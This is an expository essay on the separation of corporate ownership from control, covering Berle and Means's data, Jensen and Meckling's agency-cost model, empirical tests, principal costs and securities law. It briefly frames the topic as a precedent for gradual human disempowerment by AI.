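# The separation of ownership and control as a precedent for disempowered principals

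## What Berle and Means found in 1932

Ownership and control are separated when a company's shareholders hold the title and the claim to profits but its managers make the decisions. The idea became famous in the United States during the Great Depression, when Adolf Berle, a law professor at Columbia University, and Gardiner Means, an economist, argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that scattered shareholders had lost control of much of American industry. Over the following decades, reformers and investors looked to the courts, boards of directors, takeovers, incentive pay and large investment institutions to make managers accountable to shareholders again.

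Economists call shareholders principals and managers their agents. An agent does a task for a principal and has some freedom to decide how. Lawyers are agents of their clients in this sense, and officials are agents of the public. Large companies provide a long record of what happens when principals lose control of their agents. That record is relevant to a newer dispute over "gradual disempowerment", the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover. If managers drifted from their shareholders' interests and later returned to them, there is some reason to expect the same of other agents, unless whatever brought the managers back worked only because they were human.

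### The parts of a public company

A public company raises money by selling shares that anyone may then trade on a stock exchange. A share usually gives its holder a vote and a claim to part of whatever remains after the company has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes. Shareholders elect a board of directors, normally at an annual meeting, but do not vote on what to make or whom to hire. The board appoints the senior managers and can dismiss them. A shareholder who does not attend the meeting can sign a proxy, a form that authorises someone else to cast their votes.

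Formally, authority runs from shareholders to directors to managers. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, the article that supplied most of the book's statistics, instead distinguished three roles. Owners have interests in an enterprise, "the control" has power over it, and managers act on its behalf. One person can fill all three roles, as Henry Ford more or less did at the Ford Motor Company, but in a large company with many shareholders, different people can fill them. For practical purposes, Means located control in whoever could actually choose the board of directors or a majority of it.

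### The 200 largest companies

Means applied this test to the 200 largest American companies outside finance at the end of 1929. They were 42 railroads, 52 public utilities and 106 industrial companies, and by his estimate they held nearly half of all corporate assets outside banking and insurance. He relied on industrial manuals, newspaper reports and, where these failed, what people on Wall Street generally believed. The economist Robert Larner repeated the exercise with data for 1963. *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (Cheffins and Bank, 2009) gives the company counts from both studies, and the shares of wealth come from Means's 1931 publication.

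| Class of control | Basis of control | Companies, 1929 | Share of the 200 companies' wealth, 1929 | Companies, 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership | One person or a small group owns nearly all the shares | 12 | 4% | 0 |
| Majority control | One person or a small group owns more than half | 10 | 2% | 5 |
| Legal device | A small investment carries most of the votes | 41 | 22% | 8 |
| Minority control | A large minority stake dominates | 46½ | 14% | 18 |
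| Management control | No holder is large enough to direct the company | 88½ | 58% | 169 |
| Receivership | A court-appointed receiver runs the company | 2 | negligible | none |

(Means counted a few companies half in one class and half in another.)

The most important boundary is between minority control and management control, which Means drew at roughly 20% of the votes, though he admitted that this figure was arbitrary. He was more cautious in practice. No company he classed as management-controlled had a known dominant holder with more than 5%, and he usually treated companies whose dominant holder had between 5% and 20% as jointly controlled by that holder and the management. He also followed chains of ownership upwards. If a railroad's dominant shareholder was another railroad that was controlled by its managers, he classed both as management-controlled.

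Legal devices also separated ownership from control. The most common one among the very large companies was the pyramid, in which an investor buys just over half of company A, which owns just over half of company B, and so on. Each layer roughly halves the investor's share of the property at the bottom but leaves the investor's control of it intact. Investing less than $20 million of their own, the two Van Sweringen brothers used a pyramid to control eight major railroads with combined assets of more than $2 billion. The railroads' other shareholders benefited little from having a controlling owner.

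No company in the management class had such an owner. The Pennsylvania Railroad was the extreme case. Its largest shareholder at the end of 1929 was an employees' association with 0.34% of the stock. The twenty largest holders together had 2.7%, and no director held as much as 0.1%.

### How managers stay in charge without shares

Means described how management comes to choose the board when no shareholder owns enough shares to do so. Before the annual meeting, management sends every shareholder a proxy form naming a committee that management has picked. A small shareholder can sign the form, ignore it, or attend in person and cast a handful of votes among millions, but none of these affects the outcome. The committee votes the signed proxies for management's candidates, and the new board keeps management in place. Means could find only one close parallel, the Catholic Church, where the pope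 selects the cardinals and the cardinals select the next pope.

An outsider can send out proxy forms too, but at great expense. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of the votes in the Standard Oil Company of Indiana, wanted to remove its chairman, Colonel Robert Stewart. Stewart refused to resign or to let Rockefeller use the company's proxy machinery. Rockefeller hired eminent lawyers and wrote to the shareholders at considerable cost. Four days before the election both sides were claiming majorities, but Rockefeller won with 59% of all the votes outstanding. Means doubted that a less rich and less famous holder of 15% could have won, and he thought the case marked the rough limit of minority control.

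A shareholder with an ordinary stake would not even try to replace the board. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and better management would raise its value by 1%, or $100 million. A shareholder with 0.01% of the company, a holding of $1 million, would gain $10,000. A campaign to replace the board might cost $5 million, so this shareholder would lose heavily by paying for one even if victory were certain. Shareholders as a group, however, would gain far more than the campaign cost. This is the free-rider problem, in which each member of a group tends to leave a costly effort to the others because all share the benefit.

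A campaign is worthwhile for a shareholder, roughly, only if their fraction of the shares, multiplied by the chance of winning and the resulting rise in the company's value, exceeds the cost. If a campaign costs $5 million and could raise the company's value by $100 million, a shareholder certain of success needs more than 5% of the company, and one with an even chance needs more than 10%. The threshold is probably higher in practice, because the incumbents can charge their own defence to the company and so make the challenger pay part of it. The need for a large stake also explains why later writers attach importance to the "blockholder", a shareholder who owns enough of the company to make watching the managers worthwhile. VoxEU's *The role of blockholders in governance* notes that a company with a million shareholders can still face serious oversight if one of them is a blockholder.

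Small owners are therefore not foolish or lazy to stay passive, and telling them to take their duties seriously would change little. They can sell their shares, but a small buyer would then be in the same position.

### How well the figures have held up

The evidence for 1929 was weaker than the book's reputation suggests. Cheffins, in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*, points out that the 88 companies were a minority of the 200, and that only 21 of them qualified on direct evidence that no shareholder held 20% or more. For the others, Berle and Means either presumed that managers were in control because it was unclear who was, or inferred it from the managers' control of a corporate shareholder. American Telephone and Telegraph, a favourite example, had about 7,000 shareholders in 1900 and well over 400,000 by 1932. Lipartito and Morii, in *Rethinking the Separation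 of Ownership from Management in American History*, call it quite exceptional, and many American firms still had substantial family owners. The number of shareholders at the typical public company rose rather slowly in the decades before 1920, according to *Ownership and Control of American Public Corporations, 1880–1920*.

Better data soon became available. In 1938 the economist Robert Gordon updated the study for 155 of the 200 companies, using filings made under disclosure rules introduced in 1935. Cheffins and Bank report that directors, officers and outside holders of 10% or more together owned only 18% of the stock on average. Gordon concluded that the separation had gone far. A government study of 1940 seemed to point the other way. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the share markets, prepared *The Distribution of Ownership in the 200 Largest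 Non-Financial Corporations* for a committee that Congress and President Roosevelt had set up to investigate the concentration of economic power. The government could demand information that Means had to guess, including the holdings of each company's twenty largest shareholders. The staff found that only 61 of the 200 companies had no centre of control. They put 77 under families, 56 under other corporations and 6 under a combination of the two.

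Much of the gap between the SEC staff's findings and those of Berle and Means comes from definitions, so the staff's findings are less of a refutation than they appear. The staff counted a company as controlled if its largest holders had a place in management and the other shares were widely scattered, even if those holders lacked a substantial minority stake. They also classified 56 companies as controlled by "other corporations", where Means would have asked who controlled the parent. Gordon reexamined the staff's data in 1945. As Cheffins and Bank recount, he set aside 24 companies, nearly all of them majority-owned by another corporation, and noticed that many of the remaining "control groups" were two or more separate families whose holdings the staff had added together. He concluded that small, compact groups controlled probably less than a third of the other 176 companies through their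 own shares.

The 1940 figures clearly support Berle and Means on the point that managers owned little of the companies they ran. In the SEC's *The Holdings of Officers and Directors* (1940), a chapter of the same study, the staff calculated that the officers and directors of the 200 companies owned about 5.5% of the stock by value. About one in six officers and directors owned none. The 5.5% overstates what the ordinary manager owned, because forty very large holdings, including the Ford family's, made up about 60% of it.

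By the 1960s the doubts about 1929 mattered less, because the separation had gone much further. Larner found management control in 169 of the 200 largest companies in 1963, and in 75% of the 500 largest. He used a 10% threshold where Means had used 20%, which makes it harder for a company to qualify as management-controlled. The rise from 88 to 169 therefore, if anything, understates the change. Cheffins judges that Berle and Means were probably overstating the separation in 1932, but that their claim became more accurate later.

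Holderness's *The Myth of Diffuse Ownership in the United States* (2009) is the most serious modern challenge to Berle and Means. In a representative sample of American public companies, he found that 96% had blockholders, conventionally defined as holders of 5% or more. Together these blockholders owned an average of 39% of the common stock. By some measures, ownership was more concentrated than in other countries. These findings are in tension with Becht and DeLong's *Why Has There Been So Little Block Holding in America?*, which starts from the observation that the United States mostly lacks the large controlling blocks common elsewhere.

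The conflict arises partly because the companies studied were different. A representative sample includes many smaller companies, where a founder or a fund can afford a tenth of the shares, whereas Berle and Means were writing about giants, where hardly anyone can. Several holders with 5% or 10% each also differ greatly from one holder with 39%, because they have to agree with one another before they can replace a board. Even so, Holderness's figures show that the typical public company has at least one sizeable shareholder. *Mavericks, Universal, and Common Owners*, a study of largest shareholders over twenty years, finds that the largest shareholder is an activist, a non-financial blockholder or an insider in up to one-fifth of the biggest companies. In the rest, it is typically an institutional investor, such as a pension fund or index fund manager, which holds shares on behalf of other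 people. Cheffins maintains that these institutions, too, are still passive by default.

### What the authors feared

*The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer 2025) shows that Berle and Means worried above all about self-dealing, in which the people in control of a company take its wealth for themselves. Adam Smith had made a different complaint in 1776, that directors who manage other people's money will be careless with it.

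Berle and Means showed that self-dealing becomes more profitable as the controllers' stake shrinks. Suppose a group that owns 60% of a company sells it some property and makes a profit of $1 million at the company's expense. As shareholders they bear $600,000 of the loss, so they come out $400,000 ahead. If they owned only 0.1%, which is closer to what managers of the largest companies held, they would bear $1,000 of the loss and keep $999,000. Dispersed ownership therefore removes both the owners' oversight and the managers' financial reason for restraint. Controllers could also use subtler methods, such as steering profitable business to a second company of their own, trading on inside information or publishing misleading accounts. Between 1900 and 1915, several railroads went into receivership after financial mismanagement apparently designed to benefit the people in control.

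Berle and Means based their argument on an openly stated assumption that managers mainly want money for themselves. They acknowledged that a manager might instead want prestige, and could then serve the shareholders quite well if the business world measured success by profit. But a manager might just as easily reinvest profits to increase his own power, or take enough pride in his work to improve the product beyond what is profitable. They thought the interests of managers and owners were as likely as not to diverge.

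Courts required directors and managers to give the business a decent amount of attention, to be faithful to the company's interests and to use reasonable prudence. Shareholders had no effective power over the board and could rely on little else besides these legal duties. Berle and Means called the law "the only enforceable safeguard which a security owner really has", but they knew it had gaps. If a director learned that the company had struck oil and bought shares from a shareholder who had not heard, most American courts let him keep the profit, reasoning that he owed his duty to the company and the company had lost nothing.

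Ma and Shleifer offer a persuasive reconstruction of why Berle and Means did not rely on markets, or on giving managers shares, to control managers. A manager who spends a dollar of company money on an unnecessary luxury may get only three cents' worth of enjoyment from it. A 5% stake is then enough to deter him, because the dollar costs him five cents. A manager who diverts a dollar into his own account gets the whole dollar, and no stake short of full ownership makes that unprofitable. Modest incentives can therefore restrain waste but do little to prevent theft, which takes courts and penalties. Berle and Means briefly considered whether having to return to investors for new money would discipline managers, and thought it insufficient. Congress passed new securities laws shortly after the book appeared.

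The book gave examples of managers using their freedom to enrich themselves, but it did not test systematically whether they did so. George Stigler and Claire Friedland ran such a test half a century later, as described in Bratton (2020), *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited*. They took executive salaries from three studies of the late 1920s and 1930s and found no relation to the type of control once they allowed for company size. They also compared profits, and the type of control made a significant difference in only one of five regressions. These results are evidence against large, widespread plunder of shareholders. They are weaker evidence against moderate losses, because Means had classified so many companies by presumption, and mislabelling companies tends to hide a real difference between the groups. Means defended the book at the conference where Stigler and Friedland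 presented their paper, saying it had never concluded that large management-controlled companies could not be efficient.

### The disempowered principal

A principal can lose control without losing money. A disempowered principal keeps formal rights over an agent but can no longer use them to change what the agent does. The shareholders of the Pennsylvania Railroad were in this position. They still had their votes and the legal right to elect the board, but no holder or small group of holders could use them to change how the company was run.

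Separation of ownership and control differs from both willing delegation and bad service. The difference lies in what would happen if the principal objected. Means observed that an owner who does nothing is still an owner. Somebody who owns a whole firm and leaves it to a hired manager for twenty years has delegated the work but can still dismiss the manager at any time. Rockefeller was thoroughly dissatisfied with Colonel Stewart, but he had the votes and the money to remove him, and did. Means also gave the example of a child who inherits a business run by a guardian. That case is different again because the child does not yet have even the legal right to exercise an owner's powers.

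Under this definition, good results do not prove that shareholders have control. Managers may pay high dividends for decades because they are honest or care about their reputation, and the shareholders may be content. The shareholders are still disempowered, but they will discover this only when they want something the managers do not.

Disempowerment also comes in degrees. Shareholders together could outvote any management in the country, but they usually had no way of acting together that was worth the effort to any of them. Occasionally they found one. In 1929, a group of shareholders removed the management of the Childs restaurant chain, which had become unpopular, according to its critics, for trying to make its customers vegetarian.

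## Agency cost: what owners lose when managers decide

Shareholders who cannot control their managers may still earn good returns, so the loss of control does not by itself show how much money they lose. Jensen and Meckling (1976) gave the standard account of this financial loss in *Theory of the Firm*. They called it "agency cost" and tried to work out what it consists of, who pays it and why people set up companies that incur it. Their article is the third most cited in economics, according to Gane's (2022) critical history of these ideas, *Neoliberalism and the Defence of the Corporation*.

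Jensen and Meckling treated the relationship between shareholders and managers as one case of a general problem. If principal and agent both pursue their own interests, the agent will sometimes make decisions that the principal would not have made. They thought the same thing happens in universities, cooperatives and government bureaus, and at every level of management inside a firm. Writers on AI risk have since extended the analysis to AI agents. According to *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), an appraisal of his work, Jensen was motivated by the idea that people have different objectives, that the resulting conflicts are costly, and that different activities suit different forms of organisation because some forms keep those costs lower than others.

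### Monitoring, bonding and residual loss

A principal can spend money on watching and restraining the agent. Jensen and Meckling call this monitoring, which includes budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes as well as audits. The agent can also spend money on reassuring the principal, which they call bonding. A manager might pay an independent accountant to check the books, or sign a contract that forbids certain decisions, even though the contract will now and then stop him from taking a good opportunity. The agent's decisions will usually still differ from the ones that would be best for the principal. The value lost as a result is the residual loss, and agency cost is the sum of monitoring, bonding and residual loss.

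One part of the agency cost can mislead on its own. A company that cancels its audits spends less on monitoring but will probably lose more through bad decisions. This residual loss is also by far the hardest part to observe. A company can add up its audit bills, but it has no record of the profit it missed because a manager didn't bother to look for a new venture. Jensen and Meckling suspected that this neglect of new ventures was the most important conflict between owners and managers, although they built their model around office comforts.

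### A founder sells half the company

The model begins with a founder who owns all of a firm and runs it. He can spend the firm's money on perks such as a handsome office, gifts to charity or "a larger than optimal computer to play with". As sole owner, he pays for all of these himself. If he sells shares and keeps a fraction α of the firm, each dollar spent on perks costs him only α dollars, so he will want more of them.

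An example with invented numbers, all in millions of dollars, shows the consequences. The firm is worth 100 before any perks. Spending F on perks lowers its value to 100 − F and gives the founder a private benefit that he values at 4√F. (The square root means that each extra dollar of perks pleases him less than the one before.) He picks the F that maximises

α(100 − F) + 4√F

One more dollar of perks costs him α dollars and adds 2/√F to his enjoyment. He stops spending when the two are equal, which gives F = 4/α².

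As sole owner he has α = 1 and spends 4 on perks. The firm is then worth 96, the perks are worth 8 to him, and the total is 104. Nobody loses from these perks, since he gives up 4 of his own money to get 8 of enjoyment. Now he sells half the shares but keeps running the firm. With α = 0.5 he spends 16. The firm is worth 84, the perks are worth 16 to him, and the total is 100. The extra 12 of spending adds only 8 of enjoyment, so the total falls by 4.

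The sale destroys 4 whatever the buyers expect, but their expectations affect the price they pay and so determine who bears the loss. If they foresee that spending will rise to 16, they pay 42 for half of a firm worth 84 and lose nothing. The founder has 42 in cash, 42 in shares and 16 in perks, a total of 100, which is 4 less than he had as sole owner. If the buyers instead expect spending to stay at 4, they pay 48 for shares that turn out to be worth 42, and they lose 6. The founder then has 106, which is 2 more than he had as sole owner.

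Jensen and Meckling proved the general result. Outsiders who foresee how the manager's behaviour will change pay only for their fraction of the firm's reduced value, so the seller bears the whole decline. In their terms, the gross agency cost in the example is 12, the fall in the firm's value. The net cost is 4, because the founder's extra enjoyment offsets 8 of it. He will still sell if the cash is worth enough to him, perhaps because it pays for a project he could not otherwise afford or lets him spread his risks.

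Since the buyers' suspicions lower the price the founder gets, he has a reason to allay them. Suppose an audit costing 1 can hold perks to 9. After paying for the audit, the firm is worth 90 and the perks are worth 12 to the founder, for a total of 102. That is 2 more than he would have without the audit, so he will agree to it, and it makes no difference whether he or the buyers formally pay the auditor. A stricter audit that held perks to 4 but cost 3 would leave a total of only 101, so some drift is worth tolerating even when someone could prevent it.

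| $ millions | Founder keeps all the shares | Sells half, buyers foresee the perks | Sells half, buyers do not foresee them | Sells half and accepts an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on perks | 4 | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| Cost of audit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value of the firm | 96 | 84 | 84 | 90 |
| Value of the perks to the founder | 8 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Price of half the shares | – | 42 | 48 | 45 |
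| Founder's cash, shares and perks | 104 | 100 | 106 | 102 |
| Buyers' gain or loss | – | 0 | −6 | 0 |

Agency cost can also keep a firm too small. A founder who raises more outside money to expand has to sell a larger fraction of the firm, and he spends more on perks as his stake falls. Jensen and Meckling show that he will stop expanding while further investment would still be worth making if his perks stayed the same. This cost doesn't appear in the firm's books because it consists of projects the firm never undertook.

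### What a fair price leaves out

In the model, outside shares carry no votes, so their buyers are disempowered principals from the day they buy. A low enough price compensates them in full. This makes it harder to say how much the separation of ownership and control cost American shareholders. Someone who bought a few shares in American Telephone and Telegraph in the 1920s could have known they would have no say in running it and may have paid less as a result.

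But the price buyers pay reflects only the agency costs they foresee. If managers unexpectedly become more wasteful ten years later, whoever holds the shares then bears the loss. The founder wanted an audit to reassure buyers because he was about to sell. That incentive is gone once he has sold. A salaried manager who arrives long after the sale received none of the proceeds, and he gains little from reassuring anyone unless the company needs to raise new money.

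The example also gives absurd results for companies of the kind Berle and Means described. A manager with a 20% stake would spend 100 on perks, the firm's entire value. Managers of the largest American companies usually owned far less than 20%, yet shareholders still received dividends, so something besides the managers' own shares must have restrained them. Jensen and Meckling point to monitoring and to competition from others who want the manager's job, which limits how far he can stray before he is worth replacing. But this competition restrains a manager only if somebody can replace him, and Berle and Means thought that nobody could do so in many large companies.

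Jensen and Meckling warned against treating agency cost as proof that the corporation is inefficient. Steel would be cheaper if iron ore were free, but that does not make using scarce ore wasteful. Perfectly loyal managers at no cost are likewise unavailable, so comparing the corporation with that ideal is a bad case for reform. This does not show that existing arrangements are the best available. In a footnote, Jensen and Meckling accepted that a workable alternative with lower costs would prove inefficiency, and added that one would then have to explain why it had not already replaced the corporation. One possible explanation is that managers would have to adopt the alternative, and they do well out of the present arrangement.

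### Four kinds of drift

The founder in the model has only one failing, spending too much on his own comfort. Ma and Shleifer sort the complaints writers have made about managers since Adam Smith into four kinds: low effort, perks, empire building and self-dealing. A remedy for one kind may do nothing about another, or may make it worse.

Smith complained that managers made too little effort. A manager bears the whole burden of working hard, but if he owns few shares, he gets hardly any of the return. *The Agency Cost Paradigm*, a law review article, recalls a time when critics thought American managers cared more about golf than hard work, and when most or all of their pay was fixed. Rules do not help much, because outsiders see results rather than effort. Results depend partly on luck, so a lazy manager can always blame the market. The natural remedy is pay that rises when the company does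 well, which gives the manager a reason to work hard even when no one is watching.

Managers' perks are relatively easy to see. An auditor can find the company aeroplane, and the board can refuse to pay for it. Owning even a modest share of the company discourages a manager from taking the more wasteful perks.

Empire building means expanding a company, or diversifying it, beyond the point where growth is profitable. Running a bigger company brings managers power and prestige, and often a higher salary. The economist William Baumol put growth at the centre of his account of business in 1959, though he did not see it as a problem. Audits do little to prevent empire building, because an acquisition is a legitimate decision made through the proper procedures, and pay that rises with the size of the company may even encourage it. *The Agency Cost Paradigm* gives the example of conglomerates,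 companies that bought businesses unrelated to their own. The investor Peter Lynch called them "diworsefied", and the evidence seems to support the view that they lost value for shareholders. A company with plenty of cash does not need to ask investors before it expands, so the remedies Jensen later favoured were takeovers and debt, which forces managers to pay out cash.

Self-dealing, the chief worry of Berle and Means, can include selling new shares cheaply to insiders or squeezing out minority shareholders at a low price. As explained earlier, modest incentives do little to prevent such theft, so stopping it requires law. Ma and Shleifer also count excessive pay as self-dealing. But pay is also the natural remedy for low effort, so a manager with a friendly board can present excessive pay as an incentive to work harder.

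Ma and Shleifer argue that Jensen and Meckling rely on private remedies because they focus on perks. Financial incentives, some oversight and the need to return to investors for money all work reasonably well against perks. Jensen and Meckling say little about the law, perhaps because they thought American law had already dealt with theft. But they acknowledge, again in a footnote, that courts and police enforce the contracts on which the rest of the model depends. Private remedies therefore require a good deal of public enforcement, since a founder's promise to accept an audit is worth little if he can break it with impunity.

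Success in limiting one kind of managerial drift from owners' interests is weak evidence of success in limiting the others. A country might stop its managers from stealing and still leave them free to buy businesses they don't know how to run.

### Pay and profits under manager control

If managers used their freedom at the shareholders' expense, companies without a dominant owner should earn lower profits or pay their executives more than similar companies with one. Stigler and Friedland made both comparisons in *The Literature of Economics* (1983) and found little sign of either difference.

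Salaries are a sensible place to look for agency costs, since raising their own pay is about the simplest way for managers to exploit a weak board. But salary figures leave out leisure, perks and side deals, so the lack of a pay gap is mainly evidence against one form of self-dealing, excessive salaries. Profits should reflect every way managers depart from owners' interests, but they also vary for many other reasons.

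Gane reports that Stigler and Friedland presented the study at Stanford in December 1982, at a conference sponsored by the Hoover Institution to reconsider Berle and Means's book after fifty years. Most of the speakers were hostile to the New Deal, with which Berle and Means had both been associated, and Gane sees the event as an organised defence of the corporation against regulation. Stigler and Friedland called the book's reception "astonishingly uncritical" and complained that the book offered little evidence of how managers behaved. The politics may explain why they looked for weaknesses, but it doesn't affect whether their results are right. Their complaint about missing evidence was largely fair.

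In *The Structure of Corporate Ownership*, Demsetz and Lehn (1985) measured how much of the stock the largest shareholders owned in 511 large American companies around 1980, instead of using Means's categories. The five largest shareholders held 24.8% on average, but their share ranged from just over 1% to 87%. If scattered ownership lets managers serve themselves, profits should be higher where a few shareholders own much of the stock.

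They measured profit as after-tax accounting profit relative to the book value of shareholders' equity, averaged over 1976 to 1980. They did not use stock market returns because share prices presumably adjust for any mismanagement that investors expect, just as the buyers in the example pay 42 and not 48. They also allowed for regulation, company size, risk, and spending on plant, advertising and research. None of their three measures of ownership concentration was significantly related to profit. The estimates were all slightly negative, with t-statistics (the size of an estimate relative to its standard error) of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, below the usual threshold of roughly 2. They concluded that the data "simply lend no support to the Berle-Means thesis".

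### Ownership that adjusts to circumstances

Demsetz and Lehn expected to find no relation between ownership concentration and profit even if managers take advantage of scattered shareholders, so they did not infer from its absence that managers are loyal. They thought shareholders accept scattered ownership only where it brings something in return. A large shareholder has to put a great deal of wealth into one company and will want a higher return for the risk, which makes capital more expensive. Whether having a large shareholder is worth that expense depends on how much good a watchful owner can do.

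Suppose having a large owner would raise the cost of capital by $2 million a year at either of two companies. One is in a stable business, where monitoring the managers would save $1 million a year, so its ownership stays scattered. The other is in a volatile business, where monitoring would save $5 million a year, so somebody buys a large block of shares. Comparing the two companies' profits doesn't show what either would earn under the other's ownership structure.

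Demsetz and Lehn did find signs that ownership adjusts in this way. It was more concentrated in companies with unstable returns and less concentrated in very large companies and in regulated ones, where officials already do some of the monitoring. In newspaper, publishing and broadcasting companies, the five largest holders owned about 13 percentage points more than in otherwise similar companies. Nearly all of that difference came from families and individuals, who presumably enjoy owning media companies more than other businesses. Together, these factors explained about 30% of the variation in ownership concentration.

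The objection is a reason to distrust studies in which concentrated ownership seems to raise profits, and an equally good reason not to conclude from a finding of no relation that there is no agency cost. If every company had the ownership that suited it best, managers of companies with dispersed ownership could be wasting large sums and there would still be no relation between ownership and profit, because cheaper capital would offset the waste. The objection assumes that ownership moves towards whatever suits a company best. The free-rider problem is one reason to doubt that it always does, since it also discourages investors from assembling large blocks.

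Morck, Shleifer and Vishny used Demsetz and Lehn's data but looked at how much of the company its managers and directors owned, and reached a different result. They measured performance by Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of its assets. Q rose as the managers' stake went from nothing to 5%, fell between 5% and 25%, and rose again above 25%. One reading is that a small stake gives managers a reason to care about the share price, while a medium one makes them hard to remove without yet making them think like owners. But Demsetz and Villalonga point out in *Ownership structure and corporate performance* (2001) that the turning points came from the data, not from theory, and that the pattern did not hold with accounting profit instead of Q.

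Demsetz and Villalonga also ran their own test on 223 of the original 511 companies. In a simple regression, companies whose managers owned more had a higher Q, with a t-statistic of 2.14. But performance may also affect ownership, since managers who expect good results may buy shares and successful companies may hand out more of them. When Demsetz and Villalonga accounted for this, the t-statistic fell to 0.47, and they concluded that the evidence does not support an effect of ownership on performance.

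The study shows that the earlier positive findings are fragile, but an effect of some size could easily remain undetected. In the full sample, the estimated effect of managers' holdings barely moved, from 0.030 to 0.029, while the margin of error more than quadrupled. Among the 186 unregulated companies, the estimate itself fell from 0.035 to 0.007.

A sudden change of control that no shareholder chose avoids much of this difficulty. Demsetz and Lehn mention three in a footnote. Walt Disney had kept a large library of films off television, Charles Bluhdorn had used Gulf and Western to hold a big portfolio of other companies' shares, and the dominant owner of Chock Full o'Nuts had made it hold large property investments. Shortly after their deaths, the share prices rose by 25%, 42% and 22% respectively. Investors apparently thought these men's personal preferences had been very expensive.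 Three hand-picked cases cannot show how common such losses are, and hopes of a takeover may explain some of the rise. But the cases do suggest that drift can cost shareholders a great deal, even under a manager who owns a large part of the company.

### Principal costs

Owners can also lose money through their own decisions. In *Principal Costs*, Goshen and Squire (2017) use the term "principal costs" for the losses that investors cause when they exercise control. They object that corporate law scholars have spent forty years on the losses that managers cause and have treated reducing those losses as the law's main purpose.

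In Jensen and Meckling's model, the founder gives up full ownership to raise money. The model doesn't explain why many sole owners who need no outside money hire a professional to run their company, incurring agency costs without getting capital in exchange. The obvious reason is that the professional is better at the job.

*Principal Costs* separates honest mistakes, which produce "competence costs", from the pursuit of private interests, which produces "conflict costs". Investors and managers can each cause both. An activist fund that forces out a good chief executive because it has misread the accounts imposes a competence cost. Large shareholders who want different things from the company, and obstruct one another, impose a conflict cost. Agency theorists had concentrated on the conflict costs that managers cause and had studied the other costs much less.

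Moving control from managers to investors lowers the costs that managers cause and raises the costs that investors cause. Suppose a company whose managers are secure in their jobs loses $10 million a year through their drift and $1 million through shareholders' rare interventions. A new rule then lets shareholders replace the board at any time. Losses from drift fall to $4 million, but losses from interventions rise to $9 million because some campaigns remove good managers. The company now loses $13 million a year instead of $11 million, even though its managers behave better. With other numbers, the rule would save money. How much control principals have recovered is therefore a poor measure of whether they are better off.

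A later essay, *Moving from Agency Costs and Private Benefits of Control to Principal Costs* (2024), traces the idea back to Jensen and Meckling's founder, who reduces the value of his firm by enjoying perks even when he owns all of it (from 100 to 96 in the example above). This cost is different because the founder chose the perks and thought them worth the money, whereas the investors in Goshen and Squire's theory lose money they wanted to keep.

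Goshen and Squire infer that no single arrangement suits every company, and that lawmakers should normally let each one choose. Some companies go public with a staggered board, which lets shareholders replace each director only once every three years, or with two classes of shares that prevent outside shareholders from replacing the directors at all. If such restrictions only protected bad managers, these companies should do consistently worse. Goshen and Squire report that careful studies find no consistent relation between shareholders' power and financial performance.

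Their prediction is hard to refute, however, because studies would also find no consistent relation if these rules had little effect, or if the data were too noisy to show their effect. The presumption in favour of a company's own choice is strongest when a founder first sells shares, since buyers who dislike the terms will pay him less. It is much weaker for protections that managers adopt years later, when existing shareholders bear the loss.

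The most prominent advocate of shareholder power is Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School, who has campaigned against staggered boards because they shield managers from hostile bids. *New Theory in Corporate Governance Undermines Theories Relied on by Proponents of Short-Termism*, a memo that sides firmly with Goshen and Squire, notes that Bebchuk also draws on statistical studies in which companies performed better over the long term after activist hedge funds attacked them. These studies are more direct evidence about principal costs than comparisons of governance rules, because they follow companies through an actual intervention. If the improvement is real, and the funds were not simply picking companies that were about to recover, the owners' interference gained more than it cost in those cases. Goshen and Squire expect interventions to help some companies and harm others, and they would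 have the law override a company's chosen arrangement only where the market has clearly failed. Much of their disagreement with Bebchuk is about how often such failures occur.

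## Law, disclosure and boards

After the crash of 1929, Congress had little doubt that the stock market had failed investors. Within two years of the publication of Berle and Means's book, Congress passed two statutes that still govern American public companies.

The Securities Act of 1933 covers the sale of new shares. A company has to publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and managers, and buyers can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares if the registration documents contain serious falsehoods. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers companies once their shares are trading. It created the SEC, made listed companies publish regular accounts, and made directors, officers and holders of more than 10% report their own trades in the shares. It also gave the SEC authority over the proxy forms that managers had used to stay in office. Managers now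 have to tell shareholders who the candidates for the board are, what they earn and what business they do with the company.

The SEC requires companies to disclose information that others can act on, but it does not judge whether a company is well run. Disclosure solves part of the free-rider problem, because every small shareholder can read a company's accounts even though none would pay to investigate it. But a small shareholder who reads about a bad acquisition still has no reason to pay for a campaign against the board.

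The 1934 Act also included a very general ban on fraud in share dealing. In 1968 a federal appeals court applied a rule made under the Act to insiders at Texas Gulf Sulphur, who had bought shares before the company announced a huge ore discovery in Ontario. The ruling largely closed the gap that had let a director profit from news of an oil strike.

Most of the evidence that such laws matter comes from comparing countries. Ma and Shleifer review research showing that countries with better legal protection against self-dealing have more listed companies and more highly valued markets. Where protection is weak, nearly every large company has a controlling owner, and buyers pay a high premium for shares with extra votes, presumably because control lets them take so much from other shareholders. Ma and Shleifer conclude that scattered ownership cannot last where insiders regularly rob outsiders.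 If so, the Pennsylvania Railroad's scattered shareholders were partly a sign that American law already restrained theft. The Acts of 1933 and 1934 cannot have caused this scattered ownership, because Means found it in 1929.

### Loyalty, care and business judgment

Directors' duties come mainly from state law, and most large American companies have chosen Delaware's. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company or directs those who do, and every director must be a natural person, so a company cannot serve as a director. Directors and officers owe a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests ahead of the company's, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and pay attention.

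A shareholder can enforce these duties through a derivative suit, a claim brought on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company, so a holder of 100 shares gains almost nothing by winning. The suits happen anyway because courts award the shareholder's lawyer a fee when the company benefits. A lawyer who expects a $2 million fee will take a case worth a few cents to the client. The fee mitigates the free-rider problem, but the lawyer is an agent too, and may settle a good case for too little or bring a bad one in the hope that the company will pay to end it.

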